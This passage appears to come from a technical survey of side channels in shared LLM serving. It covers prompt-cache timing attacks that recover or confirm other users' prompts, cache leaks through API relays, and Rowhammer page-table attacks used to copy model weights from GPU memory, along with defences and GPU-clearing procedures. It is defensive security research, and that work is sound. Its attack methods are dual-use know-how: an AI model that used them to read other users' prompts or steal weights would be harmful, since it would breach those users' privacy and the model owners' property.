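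Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with one A100 and three collections of prompts. In one test, the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. In another, the attacker knew the template and had to recover only what the user had added:

| Collection | Complete recoveries, nothing known | Complete recoveries, template known | Candidate requests per token, nothing known | Candidate requests per token, template known |
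|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 commercial prompts with blanks | 56 | 170 | 212 | 132 |
| 153 descriptions of a role for the model | 120 | 151 | 126 | 68 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 997 | 172 | 50 |

The paper's success rate of 95 percent for unknown prompts includes partial recoveries. The attack recovered only 31 percent of the commercial prompts completely, partly because the prompts contained typing errors, emojis and unusual layouts that are hard to predict.

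Wu and colleagues also tried to recover hidden templates, which serve much the same purpose as system prompts. The attacker knew the user's text and the model's reply, and completely recovered 150 of 153 role descriptions and 995 of 1,000 instructions. The result for the commercial templates is unclear because the published counts add up to 190, but the collection contains 180 templates.

More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten candidate requests each to recover, but a few took thousands, which raised the averages. An attacker who knew the template for a fitness plan could learn a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

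These counts leave out the dummy requests. The server could process 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 dummies on each side of the candidates. Testing a single candidate therefore takes at least 35 requests, although an attacker who tests dozens of candidates together needs fewer dummies per candidate.

The attack worked less well once more than 200 users shared the server, because their prompts filled the cache and displaced the victim's. Even 200 users were a light load, since each simulated user sent 40 requests in three hours and the whole group sent less than one per second. Moving old cache entries to the host's memory or to disk would give the attacker more time. But a large service spreads its requests over many GPUs, so a guess may reach one that never processed the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud.

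### Checking a suspicion about another user

An attacker may only want to know whether a guess is true. Song, Pang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a *semantic cache*, which stores complete replies and reuses them for later questions with a similar meaning. A cached reply arrives in a fraction of a second, while a new one can take several seconds.

The attacker asked questions that linked a named person to a medical condition. When the victim had asked about the same person and condition, the attacker detected this in 81.4 percent of cases with one question and in 95.4 percent with five differently worded questions. With five questions, the attack also gave a false alarm in 15.2 percent of cases where the victim had asked about the same person but a different condition. The published average false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent is lower because half the cases it includes were unrelated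 requests.

Another test used an application that summarised documents through DeepSeek's commercial service. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each and tried to identify which ones the victim had uploaded. The attack was right in 89 percent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It worked over the internet because caching a long document saves far more time than caching one token. The same method could show a competitor which company's accounts an investment firm is studying, but only if the competitor has the same document.

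### An audit of 17 commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues examined whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they opened accounts with 17 providers. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. From a second account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and timed the reply. For comparison, they timed replies to completely new random prompts, collecting 250 timings of each kind.

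Gu, Li and colleagues compared the two sets of reply times with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. If 70 percent of the replies to repeated openings arrive within 100 milliseconds but only 20 percent of the replies to new prompts do, the gap at that point is 50 percentage points. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the largest one found. The team reported caching only if this probability was below one in 100 million, and they made the limit stricter when they ran several tests on one service.

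Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between all customers for at least one model: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected an *embedding model*, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. For the chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cache only within a customer's organization, as their documentation stated.

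Gu, Li and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding model before the paper appeared.

A provider could have a cache that the audit did not detect. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its replies, but the audit found no timing difference. Song, Pang and colleagues did find a timing difference at DeepSeek, using documents two to five times as long as the audit's prompts.

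A positive result did not mean that an attacker could read unknown prompts. Gu, Li and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token over the internet. Each guess also entered the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. For the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, they detected sharing only after the first account had sent its prompt 25 times, probably because each provider used several servers with separate caches. A user who sends a prompt to these models only once is therefore harder to spy on.

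The audit also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, whose design the company had not published, must be *decoder-only* if it is a transformer. The model answered faster when a text shared only its opening with an earlier one. In decoder-only transformers, a token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so the software can reuse those computed for a shared opening. In encoder transformers, they depend on the whole text, so a different ending changes all of them and the software can't reuse any. The timing reveals the type of architecture but no weights.

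### Customers behind a shared provider account

When a provider gives each customer account its own cache, people who use the same account still share one. Gu, Li and colleagues confirmed that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each of its own users, but the document application sent everyone's files through one DeepSeek account.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same problem at *relays*, services that forward requests from many customers to model providers. They did not need to measure time, because providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. In their basic test, customer A of a relay sent a long random prompt, customer B of the same relay sent the same prompt, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. With OpenAI as the provider, the counts of cached tokens were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows the leak, because only A had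 sent that prompt before, and the final 0 rules out a cache that reports matches for everything.

All five open-source relay programs tested leaked in this way when both customers shared a provider account, with either OpenAI or Anthropic. None gave customers separate provider accounts by default.

They also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Of 28 popular models, 12 allowed one customer to detect another's prompts on at least one route, and one did not on the route they tested. The other 15 were untested or gave no clear result. On one route, the leak appeared in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own provider account and in none of the five where each customer supplied their own account.

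On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive tokens that they had planted. Each was one of four known words, so the search was as large as in the example above. The signal disappeared when they repeated the procedure without the victim's prompt, which is good evidence that it came from the victim. The experiment shows that token-by-token recovery can work through a commercial service, but a real prompt has many more options per token. The attacker also needs stable routing, and a rate limit and budget that allow enough requests.

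Providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. This minimum doesn't protect users of coding assistants, whose requests begin with long instructions that anyone can look up. All 17 sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode were longer than 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy the instructions and guess only the user's text that follows.

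### Separate caches, salts and delays

Giving each user a separate cache stops these attacks between users, but giving each organization one still lets colleagues test each other's prompts. Gu, Li and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep most of the speed gain from caching, because different users rarely send the same long text. The blog post *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026) argues that sharing between customers provides a meaningful part of that gain. Neither source gives measurements, and the loss of speed probably depends on the service. At the quarter of a megabyte per token given earlier for Qwen3-32B, a 2,000-token system prompt takes up about 500 megabytes, so separate copies for 100 customers would take up about 50 gigabytes.

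A *salt* keeps customers' cache entries separate without giving each customer a server. The software combines this value with the text when it calculates the key for a cache entry, so the same text with two different salts produces two entries. Customers can still reuse their own entries at full speed. The server should derive the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret, because an attacker who could use the victim's salt would get access to the victim's entries.

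The salt also has to reach the software that manages the cache. Sun and colleagues tested a relay program whose component for one provider sent a separate value for each customer, which prevented the leak. The program's component for another provider sent a shared value, which allowed the leak. When requests passed through two relays, the second could undo the separation by replacing the customer's identity with its own.

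A compromise is to let customers share cache entries only for public text, such as a coding assistant's published instructions, and to keep their caches separate from the point where private text begins. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 recorded requests and calculated that this would raise costs by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent. But the operator has to know which text is public, because an attacker could still test guesses about a confidential system prompt that ended up in the shared part.

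Providers can also delay quick replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Users then lose the speedup, but the provider still saves GPU time. Shorter, random delays would only weaken the signal, as with the timing attacks on shared GPUs. Neither kind of delay would have stopped the attack on relays, which used the reported number of cached tokens.

Song, Pang and colleagues simulated a weaker defence, in which the cache matches text only in units of several tokens. With units of four, the share of tokens the attacker recovered fell from 91.5 to 49.0 percent, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. This is far less protection than one would expect from the table of guesses above, because a language model often predicts several ordinary words in a row. Longer matches also save more time and are easier to detect.

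### Current defaults

Sun and colleagues describe the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the blog post describes vLLM's defaults, and the entry for DeepSeek comes from Gu, Li and colleagues:

| Service or software | When it caches a prompt | Who shares the cache |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automatically, if the prompt is long enough | One organization |
| Anthropic's own service | When the customer requests it | One workspace within an organization |
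| Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | When the customer requests it | One organization |
| DeepSeek, as of the 2024 audit | Automatically | One user |
| vLLM | Automatically, in blocks of 16 tokens | Everyone who uses the server, unless the operator sets up salts |

Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own workspace in one organization. Company-run vLLM servers may be the most exposed, because the operator has to set up the separation.

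The blog post describes a test of vLLM 0.19.1 without salts, running a small model on a desktop graphics card. A 619-token system prompt took 69 milliseconds when it was in the cache, while an uncached prompt of the same length took 120. One request for each of five candidate prompts was enough to identify the right one. The server was lightly loaded and the attacker had the exact text, so the test shows only how easily someone can confirm a correct guess under those conditions.

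### Memory blocks that pass from one request to another

In all these attacks, the cache works as intended. The attacker learns that two texts match but never receives the victim's keys and values. An error in the serving software could cause a different kind of leak, because requests from different users use the same GPU memory one after another.

Wu and colleagues describe how vLLM manages this memory. vLLM labels each block with a *hash* (a short fingerprint calculated from the text up to that point), the time of its last use, and the number of requests using it. It keeps blocks as long as possible after a request ends and discards the oldest when memory runs out, which frees their space for other requests.

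Suppose a block with room for 16 tokens goes to a new request that fills only five positions. If nothing has cleared the block, the other 11 still hold keys and values from an earlier user. This is harmless as long as the model's kernels read only the first five. If an error in the recorded length made them read further, the earlier user's data would influence the new reply. The reply might contain parts of the old text, though the new user would not see that text directly. A similar mix-up could occur if two different texts had the same hash and the software did not compare the texts.

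In LeftoverLocals, the attacker runs their own GPU code to read data that another program left in memory. An attacker who can only send requests would need the provider's code to contain this kind of error. The timing studies provide no evidence on whether such errors exist. Song, Pang and colleagues explicitly excluded residue, and the attack by Wu and colleagues detects only correct matches.

Clearing each block before reuse would make a wrong length much less dangerous, because the kernels would read zeros. It would not help against a wrong match, because the software would be reusing the block for the valid data it still holds. Clearing may take little time, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues overwrote a local server's KV cache, but that server had no GPU and handled one user at a time.

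## Reading model weights after corrupting GPU page tables

Most of the attacks described so far recover leftover data or infer something from timing. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes single bits in a page table to give an ordinary GPU program access to all the memory on the card, including the weights of a language model that another process is running. Clearing memory after use would not stop this attack, because the attacker reads the memory while the victim is still using it.

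### What one changed bit can do

Global memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Every access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. This normally does no harm, because the memory regularly refreshes all its rows. But if a program accesses a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even if the program has no permission to access that row. Researchers call this effect *Rowhammer*. Many memory chips have a defence designed to detect such heavy use and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

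Flipping a bit in a page table can give a program access to someone else's data, whereas flipping a bit in a model's weights can damage the model but reveals nothing to the attacker. In the earlier example, the page table mapped a program's virtual page 2 to physical page 710, which is 1011000110 in binary. If the bit worth 8 flips from 0 to 1, the entry becomes 718. Whenever the program reads its page 2, the GPU then fetches data from physical page 718, even if that page belongs to another tenant. The GPU doesn't block the read because it uses the page table to determine which memory a program may use.

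One corrupted entry exposes only one page, typically 2 megabytes. But if that page holds part of the attacker's own page table, the attacker's program can rewrite its own entries and read or change any location in GPU memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues worked out where NVIDIA's driver puts page tables and how to influence their placement, so they did not have to rely on chance.

### From damaging models to reading them

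Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they searched. The flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition networks by up to 80 percent, but did not let them read any data.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by recommending *error-correcting code* (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can repair small errors. Many workstation cards offer ECC as an option.

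In 2026, three teams used bit flips to take over GPU page tables on cards with ECC switched off. GPUBreach and GDDRHammer changed entries in the last level of the page table. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that GeForge changed the page directory, one level above, to similar effect.

All three attacks also reached the host computer's memory. To do this, GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU, which restricts a GPU's access to host memory, to be off, but GPUBreach worked with it on. The IOMMU still lets the GPU write to some memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, and the driver used data from that memory without checking it. Lin, Yan and colleagues exploited this to gain *root* access, or full administrator rights, on the host.

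A fifth attack, GPUThor, also worked with ECC on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared the number of bit flips that each team found on an RTX A6000:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | What the attacker gained | Protections that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to another program's data | ECC |
| GeForge | 18 | Access to GPU and host memory | ECC and IOMMU |
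| GPUBreach | 45 | Access to GPU memory, root on the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to GPU and host memory | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Access to GPU memory, root on the host | None in the best case, otherwise IOMMU |

When a method produces more bit flips, the attacker spends less time searching for one in a useful place. With ECC off, a page-table attack on the A6000 took almost 22 hours from start to finish with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's.

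### How much of a model the attacker read

Lin, Yan and colleagues tested GPUBreach on versions of the open language models Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights. The victim's process kept the model loaded to answer requests while the attacker ran a program on the same GPU. The attacker copied all the weights, about 16 gigabytes, in about a minute and a half. LeftoverLocals, by comparison, exposed less than 2 percent of a model's weights per pass.

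They used the copy only to identify the model's family. For each layer, they calculated the weights' average, spread and share of zeros, then compared these figures with profiles of the four original models. All eleven versions matched the right family with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Mistral also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so this is a fairly crude test. The statistics also could not distinguish a fine-tuned model from its original.

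This was closed-set identification, but the copied data also included all the weights, even those of the fine-tuned versions. Lin, Yan and colleagues did not demonstrate the last step, putting the pieces in the right order and running the stolen model.

Weights are an easy target for this attack because they stay in memory for as long as the service runs. In another test, the attacker recovered a private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though the key remained in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time. Prompts and KV caches usually stay longer, so an attacker could probably read many of them too, though the researchers did not try.

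### Time-shared and partitioned GPUs

The researchers ran GPUBreach on their own machines, with the attacker and victim taking turns on the whole GPU. The attack required a GPU with ECC off and support for unified memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default, but they did not attack another customer's work in a cloud.

GPUBreach does not apply when virtual machines take turns on one GPU, because NVIDIA's software disables unified memory in that arrangement. Containers that share a GPU under Kubernetes do not have this protection. Lin, Yan and colleagues expect the attack to work under MPS as well, and list MIG and confidential computing as "unknown".

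Lin, Qu and colleagues also tested GPUThor on rented cloud A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards. With ECC off, they found between about 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte. They worked only inside their own virtual machines, so the results show that rented cards can be vulnerable, but not that one customer can read another's model.

### GDDR6 and the memory of data-centre GPUs

All the successful attacks targeted GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics and workstation cards. The largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. The table combines results from GPUThor, GeForge and the GPUHammer project's website:

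| Memory | GPUs with bit flips | GPUs tested without finding any |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop version), A10, L4, L40, several RTX Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | None | A30, A100 |

Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000.

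A test that produces no bit flips is weak evidence that a GPU is safe. Lin, Qu and colleagues developed GPUThor by studying how the A4000 to A6000 cards protect their memory. Other cards may have different protections that a new method could get around, or they may not be vulnerable at all. Nobody had flipped bits on the A6000 before GPUHammer either. NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper, whose data-centre GPUs use HBM.

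Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also have built-in error correction, which hides single bit flips from an attacker. But researchers have already defeated similar protection in the DDR5 memory of ordinary computers.

MIG is available mainly on GPUs with HBM, so researchers have had little opportunity to test whether a bit flip in one instance could expose another's memory.

### Getting past error correction

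The A6000's ECC adds one extra byte to every 16 bytes of data. Within each 16-byte unit, it can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but it can't correct two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different bit, so the hardware "corrects" that fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

Earlier attacks produced too few bit flips for two or three to fall within the same 16 bytes, but Lin, Qu and colleagues produced enough. With ECC on, they found 94 uncorrectable errors and one undetected triple error in four banks of an A6000, which hold about half a gigabyte, or roughly 1 percent of the card's memory. The triple error and 26 of the others were located where they could redirect a page-table entry.

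The triple error gave the attacker lasting access to GPU memory and root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. With a double error, the GPU stops all programs after about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough to get root if the IOMMU was off, but it is too short to copy a model, because an attacker could copy less than 2 megabytes at the speed GPUBreach achieved. Root access survives the GPU's crash, though, so the attacker could probably find the model's files on the host, or wait until the service loads them again.

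In these tests, the attacker was an ordinary user of a workstation who gained administrator privileges, and there was no second tenant. Lin, Qu and colleagues did not repeat their language-model weights experiment with ECC enabled.

GPUThor concludes that NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC is insufficient. That is right for the A6000, but ECC still makes the attack much harder. It stops the four earlier attacks and corrects nearly all of GPUThor's bit flips. Preparing the attack took about four days with ECC on, compared with about a minute without it. The attacker also has to prepare on the victim's own card, because the weak cells differ between cards. This is a serious obstacle for a cloud customer who may get a different card with each rental, but less of one for an employee with access to a shared workstation.

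ECC uses 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. Operators can also watch for sudden increases in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Lin, Qu and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026. The company asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

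Lin, Yan and colleagues propose that NVIDIA's driver keep page tables away from memory that programs can use, so that no program can disturb them from neighbouring rows. This would require only a software change, but they did not build or test it. Checking the data that the driver receives from the GPU would close their attack's route to root on the host, but would not protect other tenants' GPU memory. New memory chips could count how often each row is used and refresh its neighbours before their data is corrupted, which would address the cause but not help owners of existing cards.

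### Scattering a model across memory

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) examines how to turn a copy of GPU memory back into a working model, a step that GPUBreach left out. Serving software normally stores weights in long, continuous stretches, which makes them easier to reassemble. Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and the correct answer to one question. They joined neighbouring pages, tried different orders and checked whether the model gave that answer. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model within about eight hours. However, they had made the copy with a modified GPU driver, which an ordinary tenant can't install on the host.

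Their defence, CloakLM, makes the pieces harder to reassemble:

1. It loads the model's layers in random order.
2. It scatters each layer over separate 2-megabyte pages of physical memory, and can move them again later. The page table still presents them to the model as one continuous stretch.
3. It fills idle capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless transfers, which slows down anyone copying data over the same connection.

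For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the share of address ranges stored in contiguous physical memory fell from 91 to 2 percent. The attacker could no longer rebuild even 64 megabytes within the same eight hours. That amount fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

However, a better attacker would not try every order. CloakLM does not encrypt the weights, so each page still contains about a million readable values if a weight takes up 2 bytes. If the victim fine-tuned a public model, the attacker might be able to match each page to the most similar part of the original. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

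They also emulated an attack that records the data travelling to the GPU over PCIe. Loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen model's accuracy from about 90 to 50 percent, no better than guessing between its two possible answers. The model was a small image classifier, so it is unclear how well the defence would protect a large language model.

The scattering did not measurably change the speed of individual processing steps. Moving the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and overall performance remained stable when the pages were moved once every 1,500 steps. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, processing pauses for 1.5 seconds every 45 seconds, or about 3 percent of the time. An operator who moves the pages only once, when the service starts, avoids these pauses but gives an attacker more time to work out the arrangement.

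The meaningless transfers added 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-weight model and 36 seconds to that of a 30-billion-weight model. They increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. This delay offers little protection by itself for a model that stays loaded for weeks.

CloakLM probably would not stop GPUBreach. Jain and colleagues designed it against attackers who capture raw data from outside the serving system, for example with a device on the PCIe connection. They explicitly exclude attackers who run malicious GPU kernels, gain extra privileges or can read the page tables. A GPUBreach attacker does the first two. With access to all GPU memory, the attacker could also find the victim's page tables, which record where every page belongs. The attacker could use them to undo the scattering and would then only need to put the layers in order.

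## How cloud providers assign and clear GPUs between customers

A cloud provider can prevent many of the attacks described so far by giving each GPU to only one customer at a time. But it also has to remove any data left on the GPU before the next customer gets it. Providers publish much more about how they assign GPUs than about how they clear them.

### Whole GPUs and fractions

Providers usually rent out a whole GPU in *pass-through* mode, which connects it directly to one virtual machine. Only the driver in that machine then accesses the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through*.

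Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses pass-through for its machines with whole NVIDIA L4 cards (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*). In July 2025, it began renting fractions of an L4, down to an eighth of the card with 3 gigabytes of memory. These were its first machines with partitioned GPUs, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). Two months later, it added them to AppStream, its service for streaming desktop applications (AWS, *Amazon AppStream 2.0 adds support for fractional GPU instances*, 2025).

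The L4 does not support MIG, so customers who rent a fraction of a card probably take turns on the whole chip, as users did on the virtualized A10 that Jin and colleagues attacked. AWS offers these fractions mainly for graphics but also for machine-learning research. The model in the L4 example has 16 gigabytes of weights, which would not fit in even half a card.

Google also provides whole GPUs in pass-through mode for most purposes, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU instances*. It rents fractions of a GPU only on its G4 machines, where several virtual workstations can share one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. For training and running large models, Google recommends machines with GPUs from the A100 to the GB300, and it does not list fractions of these GPUs. Google does not allow G4 machines on servers reserved for one customer.

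Microsoft rents out fractions of an A10 on Azure, where Jin and colleagues recorded some of their traces. Their attack relied on timing, so it provides no evidence of how Microsoft clears a GPU between customers.

Lambda, which specialises in renting out GPUs, assigns each one whole to a single customer's machine. A reply in the company's name to tox46's forum question, *Are "Public Cloud" instances resources shared?*, explained that the GPU stays with that machine until the customer shuts the machine down for good. Lambda then permanently deletes all data and returns the GPU to the pool.

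### What providers promise about clearing

Lambda's reply gives no method for deleting the data and does not specifically mention GPU memory. AWS, by contrast, says that when a customer stops a virtual machine, the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, sets that machine's memory to zero before allocating it to another virtual machine. This most likely refers to the server's main memory. It may not cover GPU memory in pass-through mode, where the customer's driver manages that memory.

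*The components of the Nitro System* describes AWS's server hardware and hypervisor. The hypervisor assigns GPUs to virtual machines and handles hardware errors, but the document does not mention resetting or clearing a GPU between customers. Elsewhere, AWS promises that its staff cannot access data that customers send to a GPU, but this promise does not protect the data from the next customer.

| Provider | How it assigns GPUs | Resetting and clearing GPUs |
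|---|---|---|
| AWS | Documented: whole GPUs and fractions of an L4 | Clearing implied at most; reset not stated in its description of the Nitro System |
| Google Cloud | Documented: whole GPUs and fractions on G4 machines | Not stated in *About GPU instances* |
| Lambda | Documented on its forum: whole GPUs | Deletion of "all data" documented; clearing of GPU memory only implied |
| Civo | Implied: hardware that several customers use | Clearing described as necessary |

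*GPU Cloud security*, published by the smaller cloud provider Civo, warns that data from a previous customer's training run can remain in GPU memory and that providers have to clear it between workloads. The warning does not describe a procedure for doing so.

AWS makes stronger promises about leaks through the processor and main memory. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that virtual machines never share pages of memory and never use the same processor core at the same time. Separate pages would stop one customer from using Flush+Reload to read another's tokens. AWS makes no such promises in that document about a GPU's caches or TLBs. Customers can pay to have a server to themselves, but only while they are renting it.

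### Data that survived a change of virtual machine

In 2014, *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, by Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, tested whether data in a GPU's global memory survived a change of user, a GPU reset, a system restart or a change of virtual machine. One program wrote recognisable text to the memory, and a second looked for it after each of these events. On the researchers' own server, a new virtual machine could read text left by one they had just deleted, with both hypervisors they tried, Xen and KVM.

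The result depended on ECC. With ECC on, loading NVIDIA's driver cleared the memory, apparently to prepare it for error correction rather than to protect data. With ECC off, the text survived even a GPU reset and disappeared only after a hard reboot. The next user could still read the text with ECC on if the GPU was in *persistence mode*, which keeps the driver loaded between programs so that they start faster.

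Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on and persistence mode off by default, so new customers should have received cleared memory. Maurice and colleagues could not check this between customers because they had no guarantee of getting the same physical machine twice. Amazon told them it already dealt with the problem before handing over a machine, but gave no details. The cards they tested are long out of date, and current drivers may behave differently, but their results show that resetting a GPU does not necessarily clear its memory.

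### Sharing GPUs between teams under Kubernetes

An organization that runs its own Kubernetes cluster has to make similar decisions for its teams. By default, a program's container gets one or more whole GPUs, even if it needs only part of one. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* calls this inefficient and potentially costly, and lists MIG, time slicing and MPS as alternatives.

According to NVIDIA, MIG isolates memory and faults, but time slicing isolates neither. AWS warns that time slicing does not isolate memory or compute, and recommends MIG for programs that need isolation. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* and the documentation of Scaleway, a European cloud provider, also contrast time slicing's shared memory with MIG's hardware isolation.

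Google Cloud describes time slicing more optimistically, as isolating address spaces, performance and errors in software. Its claim about address spaces is compatible with NVIDIA's warning if that warning is about programs using up memory, since Google itself says time slicing enforces no memory limit. But the two companies contradict each other about errors, and it is safer to plan for NVIDIA's version because NVIDIA makes the GPU and its scheduler. For MPS, Google warns that programs must tolerate limited memory protection and error containment.

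Google does not state in the same guide what happens to a container's GPU memory when the container ends. The operator can't reset a shared GPU at that point without stopping the other teams' programs, so the teams depend on the driver to clear memory. If a server uses persistence mode, the operator should not assume that the driver clears memory just because ECC is on.

It is sensible to give each team its own GPU or MIG instance and use time slicing only within the team. Google recommends combining MIG with time slicing to make better use of a GPU, and this combination also separates teams. AWS's *Using GPU partitions in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes a similar use of MIG for an organization's own tasks. On some GPUs, a team might still identify a neighbour's model through timing leaks between MIG instances.

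Under time slicing or MPS, Google's monitoring reports load and memory use for the whole server, not for each container. An administrator who notices that an unusual amount of memory is reserved would need another tool to find out which team's program reserved it.

### A sound handover

Before giving a GPU to another customer, an operator should take six steps:

1. End every program that is using the GPU.
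2. Reset the GPU.
3. Overwrite all of its global memory.
4. Clear local memory, registers and caches, and confirm that this worked.
5. Compare the firmware with a trusted copy.
6. Return the GPU to the pool if every step succeeded. Otherwise, keep it out of service.

NVIDIA's standard reset does not work while any programs are running, according to the hosting company ServerMO, so they have to end first. It also doesn't work while MIG is on, so an operator who wants to hand over one MIG instance has to clear it separately while the other instances keep running.

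A reset stops anything the previous customer left running. On AMD GPUs, programs then have to recreate their memory allocations and reload their kernels, according to AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*. The hardware and the reset method determine how much of the server a reset disrupts. AMD also advises checking the links between GPUs for new errors before resuming work. Some error counters never return to zero, so the operator needs to record them before the reset.

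An ordinary program may not be able to overwrite all of a GPU's memory. Maurice and colleagues wrote a CUDA program that reserved and overwrote as much memory as it could. When they then read the card's entire memory by another route, they found data that the program had missed. They attributed this to fragmentation, which can prevent a program from reserving every free piece of memory. The operator should therefore clear memory by its physical addresses or with a driver or hardware function that covers the whole card.

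On-chip memory needs to be cleared separately, because overwriting global memory does not reliably replace what is in local memory or registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can run the cleaner shader on supported AMD GPUs, even for a single partition. On NVIDIA's H100, switching confidential computing on or off requires a reset that is also meant to clear memory, registers and on-chip storage. This does not show that providers use the reset every time a GPU passes between customers.

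A customer with direct control of a GPU might alter the firmware stored on the card, and clearing the card's memory would not undo this, so providers also need to check the firmware. AWS checks a server's firmware before the processors start and uses a separate chip to stop customers from changing it, but it does not specifically mention the GPU's own firmware.

### The cost of clearing

Clearing takes very little time. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can transfer at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so overwriting all of it takes at least

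80 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds, or 24 milliseconds.

Reading the memory back to check the result takes at least another 24 milliseconds. A MIG instance with an eighth of the card's memory and bandwidth takes as long as the whole card.

Giving each customer a separate GPU wastes far more capacity than clearing memory between customers. If a customer rents an H100 for an hour and uses it for 15 minutes, it sits idle for 45 minutes, in which the provider could have overwritten its memory about 113,000 times. If eight customers each need an eighth of a GPU, giving them separate ones takes eight GPUs instead of one.

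Overwriting the memory probably takes less time than the rest of the handover. If the whole procedure takes one minute and rentals last an hour on average, the GPU is out of service for about 1.6 percent of the time, which hardly justifies leaving memory uncleared. With five-minute rentals, that rises to almost 17 percent, so a provider that sells very short jobs has more reason to skip steps.

Under time slicing, a waiting program still needs its data in global memory, so the operator can't clear that memory at every switch. Clearing it would also take 24 milliseconds for each 2-millisecond slice, leaving the GPU little time for anything else. The operator can realistically clear only the much smaller on-chip memory at every switch, as AMD's optional operating mode does.

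### Testing with canary data

Operators can check their own clearing with a *canary*, recognisable data that should be gone after the handover. Maurice and colleagues used one for global memory, and the number 123 served the same purpose in LeftoverLocals. A thorough test could work like this:

1. The operator records the GPU's unique ID, driver version, and ECC and persistence settings.
2. A program for the first tenant fills global memory with a random marker and numbers each block. It also writes a marker to local memory and registers.
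3. The operator runs the normal handover.
4. A program for the second tenant runs on the same GPU and searches for the markers without first writing anything.
5. The operator repeats the test with clearing switched off. If the second program still finds nothing, the test does not work.

The block numbers show which parts of memory the handover did not clear. The operator should also test what happens after a crash, when a program may not have cleared its own memory, and repeat all the tests after each driver update. AMD's driver stopped clearing some memory on allocation in 2019, and the problem remained until 2026.

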